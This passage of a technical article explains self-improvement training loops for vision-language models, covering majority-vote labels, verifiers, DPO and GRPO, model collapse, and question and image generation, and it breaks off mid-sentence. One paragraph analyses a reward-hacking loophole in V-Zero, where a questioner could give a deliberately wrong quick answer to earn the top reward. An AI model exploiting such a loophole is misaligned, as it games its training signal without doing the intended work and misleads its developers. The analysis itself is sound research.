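# Training multimodal models on their own outputs, with and without outside tools and models

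## How a model is trained on its own outputs, and what counts as outside help

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. If a user gives it a photograph of a kitchen table and asks how many mugs are on it, the model replies with a number or a sentence. Developers have mostly trained these models on examples that people wrote, each with an image, a question, and a correct answer that serves as the label. The main expense is people's time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Vision-Zero* that Visual Genome, a large set of described images, took 33,000 annotators, and that Ego4D, a set of videos, took more than 250,000 hours of annotation.

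The alternative is to let the model make its own training material. It writes questions about unlabelled images, answers them, keeps the answers that pass some check, and trains on those. The updated model then repeats the process. Researchers call this self-improvement, self-evolution or self-play. The repeated cycle is a self-improvement loop, and the model before the first round is the seed model. Pipelines differ most in the check, which can come from the model itself, a hand-written program, an image-text scorer (a small model that rates how well a text fits a picture), or another general model.

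### One round with a photograph

He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, describe a simple way to train a model on its own outputs. They took 47,000 web images, including charts, medical images, exam pages and driving simulations, but did not use the questions and answers that came with them. Instead, one copy of a seed model, the questioner, writes questions about an image, and a second copy, the solver, answers them.

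1. The questioner takes an image and writes several questions about it.
2. The solver answers each question several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the label. This is a majority vote, and the share of answers that agree with it is the confidence.
4. A filter keeps questions with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.75 and drops the others as too easy or too erratic.
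5. The solver trains on the kept questions. An answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, any other answer 0.
6. The new questioner and the new solver start the next round.

The questioner is also trained, at the start of each round, while the solver stays fixed. Its reward is 1 − |2c − 1|, where c is the solver's confidence. The reward is 0 if all the solver's answers agree, 0.8 if three in five agree, and 1 if half agree. He et al. subtract a penalty for near-duplicate questions, because the questioner will otherwise keep generating the same hard question once it finds one.

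After three rounds, the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks rose from 30.61 to 47.27. Much of the gain comes from one yes/no test of hallucination, where the score rose from 32.81 to 90.54. On MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, the score rose from 36.24 to 38.07.

The weakness of this method is that the vote can be wrong. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph of one mug, where the model answers "two" in three of five samples. "Two" becomes the label, so training rewards the wrong answer and treats the correct one as a mistake. Agreement is 0.6, so the question would pass VisPlay's filter. Agreement measures how hard the solver finds a question, and the vote can be wrong at any level of agreement.

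Other pipelines keep the order of the stages and replace one or two of them. *RISE* (2026) alternates between questioner and solver more often, adds a "quality supervisor" for the questions and labels, and balances the skills that the questions cover. In *MM-Zero*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) have the model write code that draws images, so the loop needs no photographs. Heakl and colleagues replace the vote with fixed programs that compute each answer from the model's own description of the image.

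### Revising an answer is not training

A model can also improve an answer without further training. It can write a draft, criticise it and write another, or it can answer 32 times and report the most common result. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses separate notation for training and revising. Training turns a model m₀ and a self-made dataset D into a new model, m₁ = I(m₀, D). Revising turns a response r₀ and some context c into a new response, r₁ = R(r₀, c), but leaves the model unchanged, so it starts again from r₀ the next time it gets the same question. A pipeline can combine the two by adding revised answers to its training set.

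The choice affects scores, though less clearly than the notation suggests. *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 17 benchmarks. Five rounds of critique and revision left its scores 2.84% below those it achieved unaided. Training on practice examples it had made itself raised its scores by 6.39%, but placing such examples in the prompt, without any training, raised them by 6.98%.

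The term "self-improvement" is also used in different ways. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts refining answers as one stage of self-improvement, alongside data acquisition, data selection and training. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of AI agents, also includes changes to prompts, memory and tools. A reported "self-improvement" may therefore involve no change to the model's weights.

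### DPO: learning from pairs

Once a pipeline has labels, it needs a rule for using them to update the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate only the accepted answers, while DPO and GRPO also use the rejected ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same question. Before it, developers first trained a separate reward model on people's preferences, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward without letting the language model drift far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. For the ideal outcome of that older procedure, the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the question. Here π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, and π_ref is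 the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Compare two answers to one question and the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the model's own probabilities:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The better answer is y_w and the worse one is y_l. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

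In the mug example, suppose the seed model gives "one" a probability of 0.2 and "two" a probability of 0.4, and the label marks "one" as better. At the start π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training then moves the probabilities to 0.4 for "one" and 0.2 for "two", the ratios become 2 and 0.5, and their logarithms +0.693 and −0.693. With β = 0.5, the bracket is 0.693, σ is 0.667 and the loss falls to 0.405. The strength of the next update is proportional to one minus σ, so it drops from 0.5 to 0.333. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore have less and less effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make a model degenerate.

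The same weighting has a drawback in a loop that makes its own labels, because a wrong label pulls the model back harder the further training has moved it towards a right answer. Suppose that at this second point the pair has "two" marked as better. The bracket is −0.693, σ is 0.333 and the update has a strength of 0.667, twice that of the correctly labelled pair.

*Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (2024) describes an early vision-language loop of this kind. For each image and prompt, the model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely next word and another by random sampling. The same model then critiques both answers, labels one better and the other worse, and trains on the pair.

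### GRPO: learning from groups

Most of the 2025 and 2026 loops described above use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in text models. The model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and is trained to make higher-reward answers more likely. Judging whether a reward is high requires a point of comparison. The older algorithm, PPO, gets one by training a second network, usually of similar size, to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, meaning the samples for the same question. Because GRPO relies on this comparison, developers often run it with far more samples per question than older methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

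The score of answer i relative to its group is its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Say the solver answers a question eight times and three answers match the label. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. Training then maximises, over every token (a word or piece of a word) in every answer,

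$$\min\left(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right) - \beta\, \text{KL}$$

where ρ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model sampled it. With ε = 0.2, a token in a right answer earns no further credit once it has become 20% likelier. The KL term is a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model.

The advantages depend heavily on how many of the eight answers are right:

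| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Correctness therefore provides no training signal on a question that the solver always or never gets right. The KL penalty still applies, and so does any reward for something other than correctness. Heakl and colleagues, for instance, give 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the required format. If all eight answers are correct and one breaks the format, the rewards are seven 1.0s and one 0.9. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, which train the solver to follow the format but not to answer the question about mugs.

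The filter in the loop removes questions that give no training signal. Before training, Heakl and colleagues have the solver answer each question eight times and drop the question if none or all of the answers are correct. They also split their question types into thirds by difficulty and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on each third alone. The model's average over ten benchmarks rose from 59.2 before training to 60.8 with the easy third, 62.4 with the middle third and 61.1 with the hard third. Removing the filter from the full pipeline lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so questions without a signal seem to waste computing time more than they do harm.

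Here, "right" means "matches the label", even if the label is wrong. With the voted label, the formula gives each "two" among the five mug answers +0.82 and the correct "one" −1.22, so training discourages the correct answer more strongly than it encourages each wrong one.

### The survey's six levels

Deng and colleagues order methods by the source of their data, from people to the model alone, and give an example for each level.

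- L0, no self-improvement: people collect and curate all the data. The example is Flamingo, a vision-language model from 2022.
- L1, human-guided improvement: the model writes answers and people choose the ones they prefer, as in RLHF-V.
- L2, peer improvement: external models such as GPT-4V supply the data. The example is LLaVA, an early open model built with GPT-4's help.
- L3, hybrid self-improvement: the model collects its own data but calls on outside augmentations or verifiers. The example is Calibrated Self-Rewarding, which combines the model's own scores with those of an image-text scorer.
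- L4, conditional self-improvement: the model runs its own data loop, except that the images come from existing datasets. The example is RLAIF-V in the variant where the model supplies its own rewards.
- L5, high self-improvement: the model generates and curates both images and text. The examples are SUDER and UniRL, which train unified models, meaning models that can both read and generate images.

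Hybrid pipelines are thus in the middle, at L3. (The reference printed beside Calibrated Self-Rewarding in that row leads to a different 2024 paper with the same first author.) The word "peer" at L2 is loose, because GPT-4V was much stronger than the models that learned from it, and a stronger teacher raises different issues from a peer of about equal strength.

The scale is a fair first guide, but it puts two separate changes in one sequence. The step from L3 to L4 removes outside verifiers, and the step from L4 to L5 removes outside images. A pipeline can remove one without the other. Heakl and colleagues use images from an existing dataset, which suggests L4, and programs that people wrote, which suggests L3 if a program counts as an outside verifier. Li and colleagues use no outside images, which suggests L5, but a separate program must run their model's code to produce a picture.

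### Three questions to ask of any pipeline

"Self-contained" and related terms are used just as loosely. Kaya and colleagues call a setting self-contained if it has only one trained model, with no separate teacher, verifier, retriever or image generator, though fixed tools and renderers may carry out what the model specifies. Yang and colleagues use "self" for settings that may include any of these four, as long as the loop runs without people and each round builds on the last. Li and colleagues call their method "zero-data", a term that covers images and questions but not the rendering program.

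Asking three separate questions is more informative. Does any stage use another trained model? Does any stage use a hand-written program that makes or checks the data? Do the images come from outside? The table gives the answers for four cases. The last, included for contrast, is VLFeedback, a preference dataset that Deng and colleagues describe.

| Case | Another trained model? | Hand-written program? | Images from outside? |
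|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay, by He and colleagues | No | Only simple rules: counting votes, a confidence filter, a text-similarity measure | Yes, 47,000 web images |
| Program-verified loop, by Heakl and colleagues | No | Yes, question templates that compute the answers | Yes, with their labels discarded |
| MM-Zero, by Li and colleagues | No | Yes, a renderer that turns the model's code into pictures | No |
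| VLFeedback, as described by Deng and colleagues | Yes, several models write the answers and GPT-4V ranks them | None described | Yes, with instructions from earlier datasets |

Li and colleagues end up with three different sets of weights, for a proposer, a coder and a solver, but all three come from one seed model, so no knowledge enters from another model. He and colleagues use a separate language model to grade benchmark answers, and Heakl and colleagues had four other models audit their checker. Neither use counts as another trained model in the loop, because the verdicts never reached the training data.

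A method with a "no" in the first column can still involve a lot of human work. Heakl and colleagues wrote 70 families of question templates by hand, and the average gain grew from 1.9 points with ten families to 3.18 with all of them. MM-Zero uses programs differently, to draw the picture and report whether the code ran, while the labels for the hard questions come from a majority vote. Two pipelines can both get a "yes" on the program question when only one uses a program to produce its labels, so it helps to note which stage uses the program.

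The strict definition of "self-contained" allows only one trained model and requires any programs and images to be declared. The first three cases all meet it. The second is also hybrid in the broader sense, because something outside the model supplies or checks part of the data. A method is both self-contained and hybrid when its only outside help is a program.

*Vision-Zero* shows that the outside help a method uses can change from one run to another. Copies of a model play a guessing game in which several "civilians" see an image and one "spy" sees a blank. Each player gives a clue, and the civilians vote on who the spy is. A correct vote earns 1 point, an admission of uncertainty loses 0.5 and a wrong vote loses 1. The game software assigns the roles, so it can score every vote without error or another trained model. In one version, the images are 2,000 scenes of simple objects that a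 script arranged and rendered. In the others, they are 1,000 charts or 1,000 real-world pictures from existing datasets. Wang and colleagues describe the approach as "entirely independent of human experience", although people designed the game, wrote its scoring rules and picked the datasets.

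## Why the source of the labels limits what the model can learn

Training moves a model towards its labels whether or not they are correct. How much a model can gain from self-improvement therefore depends largely on how much better the labels are than the answers it would have given anyway. A model can produce better labels without help by pooling several answers or by judging them, but both methods rely on what it already gets right.

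### What a vote adds

Take a question with two possible answers and a model that gives the right one with probability p each time. For the majority of five samples to be right, at least three of them must be:

$$P(\text{correct majority}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

If each of five independent answers has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, the chances that three, four or five are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority vote is right 68% of the time. For p = 0.4 it is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single answer. With 25 samples, the vote is right 85% and 15% of the time, respectively. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model is more likely to give. If a set contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, half of the labels are right, whether the model draws one sample, five or 25.

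Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for questions with two possible answers. A small sample can miss the model's most common answer by chance, but the probability of that error shrinks exponentially as samples are added. On some questions the most common answer is itself wrong, and adding samples doesn't help. They argue that a model generally cannot detect those questions without outside supervision, because the vote can be just as decisive when the majority is wrong.

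With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, the vote will usually pick the right answer. Voting fails on the mug photograph because the errors are concentrated on "two". Training on that label then gives "two" a larger share of the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop. It also reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so votes are least reliable on the questions where the model has most to learn.

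### What a check adds

A verifier checks answers one at a time. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted answers are right. A verifier that shares the model's errors accepts more wrong answers, because whatever led the model to miscount the mugs in an image leads the verifier to the same wrong count. If it accepts 70% of the wrong answers, 28 get through with the 54 right ones, and only 66% of the accepted answers are right.

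The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds before checking times the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. Here the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The better verifier multiplies them by 4.5, while the one with shared errors multiplies them by only 1.29.

| Right before checking | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of all answers kept | Right after checking |
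|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% | 87% |
| 60% | 90% | 70% | 82% | 66% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 20% | 90% | 20% | 34% | 53% |
| 20% | 90% | 70% | 74% | 24% |

The worse verifiers keep more data, so a high acceptance rate is not evidence of good labels. The last two rows show that a verifier that works well on easy questions may leave labels for hard ones that are about as likely to be wrong as right, even if its error rates stay the same.

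Generating more candidates does not make up for a weak verifier. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated picking the best of N candidates with a verifier whose scores were only partly correlated with true quality. At a correlation of 0.5, the gain was about half that of a perfect verifier, even with 4,096 candidates.

A second verifier helps more the more its mistakes differ from the first's, and adds nothing if they are identical. Two verifiers with the rates in the top row and independent errors would together accept 81% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 97%.

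### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this reasoning into a measurement. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a generator f, and let a verifier g filter or reweight those answers. The generation-verification gap is the difference that the verifier makes:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f \text{ after reweighting by } g) - J(f)$$

Self-improvement is the case where f and g are the same model. In the example, the gap is 27 points with the better verifier and 6 points with the one that shares the model's errors. Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room left for improvement, since a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point. This relative gap is 0.68 with the better verifier and 0.15 with the other.

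A loop gains from the gap under three conditions. First, the model's answers to a question must vary in quality, or selecting among them won't help. Second, its judgements of those answers must be informative. If they correlate positively with true quality on every question, the gap is guaranteed to be positive. Third, training must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully, because the gain is at least the gap minus whatever training loses.

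Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of text-only models by sampling 128 answers per question and having the model judge each one. On school mathematics, the smallest models showed no positive gap with nearly all judging methods. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training computation. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. A model that has not learned a fact has little basis for checking it. By the same reasoning, a vision-language model that cannot distinguish two bird species will be poor at judging its own identifications, though it may well catch an error in adding up a chart's values.

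A check that is easy in principle can still be hard for the model. Checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving one, yet on 4-by-4 puzzles, filtering answers with the model's own checks changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points for three smaller Qwen-2 models. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points.

Later work also found a threshold, but not at a fixed size. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model improved on logic puzzles about two or three people, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, but it could not supply the training signal needed to learn puzzles with six to eight. The paper also notes that other training loops have improved models of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, so the threshold may depend heavily on the task and the model family.

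The gap also closes as training proceeds. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. This is partly because, once the model has learned to produce what its own check accepts, most of the remaining wrong answers are ones that the check lets through. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models self-improvement as an exponential approach to a ceiling, and proposes that a limited amount of outside data can raise the ceiling by improving the verifier.

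### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that a model may judge answers better than it writes them because it writes one word or step at a time. Suppose a solution can begin with step A, at probability 0.6, or step B, at 0.4. After A, two endings are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 0.3. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, which gives that response a probability of 0.36. Choosing the most likely step each time leads to A and misses the most likely response. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely one is computationally intractable in the worst case.

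Huang and colleagues define sharpening as training that shifts probability towards the responses the model itself scores highest. Their theorems use the simplest score, the log-probability of the whole response under the seed model. One method samples many responses per question, keeps the likeliest and fine-tunes on it. The other is reinforcement learning with a penalty β for moving away from the seed model, and its ideal result is

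$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{seed}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

If two responses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, setting β = 1 squares them and rescales the results to 0.69 and 0.31. Setting β = 0.25 gives 0.88 and 0.12. Like voting, sharpening helps if the more probable response is right and does harm if it is wrong.

The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- **Coverage.** The seed model must already give its likeliest response a reasonable probability. If that probability is 1 in 100, the sampling cost is about 100 times what it would be near certainty. For methods that only sample and score responses, Huang and colleagues prove that some such cost is unavoidable in the worst case.
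- **Realisability.** The model must be capable of representing the sharpened behaviour.
- **Margin.** For the reinforcement-learning method, the likeliest response must also beat every other by a fixed factor. This method needs a stronger form of coverage too, though a variant that actively explores can relax that requirement.
- **Usefulness.** The theorems promise convergence to the likeliest response. Whether that response is correct is an empirical matter.

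Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most likely of 50 responses often beat choosing the most likely word at each step, and fine-tuning on the responses picked this way kept some of the benefit. These results are encouraging but limited to text.

A model can also compare its answers to different questions. If it answers "two" to "How many mugs are there?" and "no" to "Is there more than one mug?", one answer must be wrong, and detecting this requires no outside label. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define coherence as the joint probability of all the answers under the model. They prove that favouring coherent answers optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, provided that the pre-trained model approximates the process that generates the true answers well. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves,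 under its own assumptions, that a model improves steadily when its outputs are made consistent across changes to the input that leave the task the same. For example, mirroring a photograph does not change the number of mugs in it.

These results qualify the claim that a model cannot detect when its own majority answer is wrong. It can detect some of these errors if they conflict with its other answers, but not if its answers are consistently wrong, as when it miscounts two mugs from every angle.

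### What an outside verifier adds, and where it leads

An outside verifier can correct such a consistent error. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on unchecked synthetic arithmetic did worse than the model that generated the data, even with 50 times as many training examples. With a verifier selecting the data, the new model overtook the generator when verifier quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect, so an imperfect verifier can be enough for one round of training.

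*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens over many rounds in linear regression, where a model estimates a set of numbers θ* from noisy data. In each round, the model generates new data from its estimate, the verifier discards points that are too far from what its own estimate θ_c predicts, and the model fits a new estimate to the rest. The verifier gives only a "yes" or "no" for each point.

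In a single round, filtering makes the estimate less noisy but pulls it towards the verifier's belief. The model improves if the reduction in noise outweighs the bias. Over many rounds the pull takes over. With θ^k for the estimate after k rounds, and ρ for a constant between 0 and 1,

$$E\|\theta^k - \theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\, E\|\theta^0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the estimate ends up at θ_c instead of θ*. The table illustrates this with the model's error from three starting points, assuming that the truth is 10, the verifier's belief is 11, there is no noise, and each round halves the distance to 11.

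| Round | Start at 14 | Start at 8 | Start at 10.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A poor model improves steadily, a model on the far side of the truth from its verifier improves and then gets worse, and a model already better than its verifier only gets worse. A stricter verifier speeds up the process but doesn't change where it ends. If the verifier is the seed model, θ_c equals θ^0, so the model has nothing to move towards.

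Yi and colleagues tested the pattern outside regression. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the most realistic 10% of its own output, as scored by a separate network. With a scorer trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's distance from real images (lower is better) fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker scorers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The regression theory assumes a single true answer and a carefully arranged set of inputs, so its exact rates do not apply to a vision-language model. Such a model would probably still drift in the same direction, because the drift comes from selecting repeatedly by one fixed standard.

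Even a perfect verifier needs suitable data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) extended the regression analysis to a verifier that measures each data point's error exactly and accepts points whose error is below a threshold. If the model generates with too little randomness, it already fits most of the accepted points well, so training corrects little. Adding some randomness lowers the final error, but adding too much raises it. With enough randomness and a tight threshold, the initial error shrinks geometrically from round to round when training updates the whole model. When training updates only part of the model, as many methods do to save compute, tightening the threshold lowers the error up to a point and then raises it.

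### Can a closed loop learn anything new?

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, argue that a loop without outside signals cannot. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the source of the data. Let X be the truth about the task, Z_t the model at round t, and S any signal that the model's own outputs do not determine. Then

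$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The last term is what the signal adds to what the model already contains. Without a signal it is zero, so the model's information about the task can only stay level or fall. Li, Sun and Deng report a judge model that they trained repeatedly on its own verdicts, with no fixed criteria. It grew harsher each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers it judged had not changed.

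The theorem is sound, but few of the loops in this field meet its conditions. VisPlay's images, for instance, come from outside and can contain facts the seed model has never seen. The rules of a game or a program that computes answers also count as outside signals. A frozen copy of the seed model is a marginal case because it can stop the criteria from drifting but adds no information in the first round.

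The inequality also does not account for the computation needed to produce an answer. A model may read all twelve bars of a chart correctly but usually get the total wrong when it answers at once. It can get the right total by adding the values step by step. Training on that total adds no information about the chart, but it can teach the model to answer correctly without the intermediate steps.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection precise. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of chess already contain every good strategy. By that standard, AlphaZero learned almost nothing from playing games against itself, because it already had the rules. Finzi and colleagues instead measure the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and show that computation can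 create such structure. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of cells after 48 applications of a simple rule. One rule produced patterns that the models learned almost at once, another produced what looked like noise, and a third produced complex patterns that the models learned slowly and only in part. All three programs were about equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, so computation alone does not guarantee useful data.

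In those experiments a program computed every training answer exactly, and in AlphaZero's case the rules of the game determined the winner. The results are therefore good evidence for using computed labels, but they do not show that a model can create knowledge by voting on its own guesses.

Reinforcement learning can also combine skills that a model has only used separately. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models first learned individual functions such as f and g, and reinforcement learning then helped them compute f(g(x)), which had been left out of their earlier training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested whether such gains are new by giving the model from before reinforcement learning up to 512 attempts per question. That model still fell behind the trained one at high numbers of attempts when it had the component skills, but it caught up within 32 attempts when it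 lacked them, which means that training had only made existing answers more frequent. Sharpening therefore explains only some of the gains from reinforcement learning.

A loop that supplies its own labels must also reward the right combinations, and there is some evidence that it can. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on majority votes over its own answers to 83 competition problems. The model occasionally solved problems that its initial majority vote had got wrong, possibly because reasoning carried over from related problems. It also began to fail on some problems that its initial majority vote had got right, which they attribute to repeated training on wrong majority answers.

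## Getting the questions and images

A pipeline needs a question and an image before it can label an answer. A text-only model can write a complete arithmetic problem by itself. A vision-language model that outputs only text can write "How many mugs are on the table?" but cannot produce the image that the question is about. Deng and colleagues list this among the difficulties that multimodal self-improvement adds to text-only self-improvement, since most of the models in use cannot generate images.

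The images can come from an existing collection, from code that the model writes, from the image generator inside a unified model, or from an outside image model. The source also affects what label information is available. A downloaded photograph usually comes with no reliable record of what it shows, whereas the code for a bar chart contains the height of every bar.

### Existing images with new questions

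VisPlay takes its images from a collection and has the questioner write the questions. The full reward for a question is

$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - |2c - 1| - \lambda \frac{k}{G}\right)$$

where c is again the solver's confidence in the voted answer, G is the number of questions written for the image, k is the number in this question's group of near-duplicates, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If four of eight questions about a kitchen table are variants of "How many mugs are there?", each loses λ/2. A question in the wrong format earns nothing.

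Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *V-Zero*, use a different reward. Their questioner writes a four-option multiple-choice question together with a quick answer, which it gives without reasoning. The solver then reasons through the question ten times, and its majority vote becomes the label. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(c,\ 1-c) & \text{if the vote matches the quick answer} \\ 0.5\,c & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

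and a badly formatted question gets −1. The idea behind the second line is that a good hard question misleads a first guess but yields to careful reasoning, so the reward rises with the solver's agreement.

VisPlay's reward and the first line of V-Zero's reward are highest when half of the solver's answers agree, which is when a vote is least reliable. The table shows this for a question with two plausible answers, where the solver picks the right one at least half the time. Over many samples, c approaches the solver's accuracy.

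| Solver's accuracy | VisPlay's reward, before the duplicate penalty | V-Zero's reward, vote matches quick answer | V-Zero's reward, vote differs | Chance that a vote of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 68% |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 99% |

A questioner that maximises VisPlay's reward therefore moves towards the top row, where the label is a coin toss. The reward also doesn't depend on why the solver's answers disagree. The solver may lack a skill it could learn, but the photograph may also be blurred or the question ambiguous, such as "How many objects are on the table?" when the table has a cloth on it. VisPlay estimates that label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds as the questions grew harder.

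V-Zero's second line avoids this problem but has a loophole. Wang and colleagues argue that their design prevents reward hacking (earning a high reward without the intended behaviour) because the quick answer and the vote will agree on a trivial question. That assumes the quick answer is the model's real first guess, which the reward does not check. A questioner that asks for the colour of a plainly white mug and gives "red" as its quick answer earns 0.5, the highest possible reward. There is little sign that this happened on a large scale. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, rated the average difficulty of the questions at 0.52 before training and 0.60 after two rounds. V-Zero also trains the solver only on questions with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.8, which would exclude the mug question.

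V-Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 49.9 to 51.9 in two rounds. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points in the first round and nothing more in the second. The larger model's improvement depended on training the questioner. When Wang and colleagues froze the questioner, the model scored 58.7 on two general tests, below the seed model's 59.3 and the full method's 61.9. Formatting may explain part of the difference, since only 64.9% of the untrained questioner's outputs were valid questions, against 99.1% after one round. Using only min(c, 1 − c) as the reward lowered scores by 0.6 points on the general tests and 0.8 on mathematics. Removing the confidence filter lowered them by 2.1 and 1.1 points.

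It is less clear whether a model's own questions can replace those written by people. V-Zero scored 51.9, against 50.8 for a model that Wang and colleagues trained on human-annotated questions about the same images. In a similar comparison for VisPlay by He and colleagues, the scores depend heavily on the yes/no hallucination test. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.3 on that test when trained on its own questions and 66.6 when trained on human ones. On the other six benchmarks, it averaged 42.9 with its own questions and 48.0 with human ones. The gap was widest on MathVerse, a test of problems with diagrams, where the scores were 39.1 and 53.2.

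VisPlay's results also vary by seed model. For MiMo-VL-7B, VisPlay reports an average that rises from 43.56 to 45.69, but the average of the seven scores beside it falls from 52.4 before training to 51.3 after three rounds.

Both methods depend on images that people assembled. V-Zero uses 4,000 pictures from sets that contain about 6,000 geometry figures and 3,000 maps, charts and spatial scenes. Its questioner can generate new questions about these pictures, but it cannot change what they show.

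### Images drawn by the model's own code

MM-Zero does not need a collection of images. Li and colleagues start with three copies of one seed model, called the proposer, the coder and the solver, and train them in turn, keeping the other two fixed each time. The proposer writes a detailed description of a picture, an easy question with its answer, and a hard question. The coder turns the description into SVG, a text format for drawings, and a fixed program renders it as an image. The solver then answers both questions.

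The easy question tests the picture. If the description includes a bar of height 42 labelled "March", the proposer might ask for March's value and give 42 as the answer. A solver that cannot read 42 from the rendered chart has probably been given a bad drawing. The hard question has no trusted answer, so the solver's majority vote supplies the label. For each proposal the coder writes N programs, and the main part of the proposer's reward is

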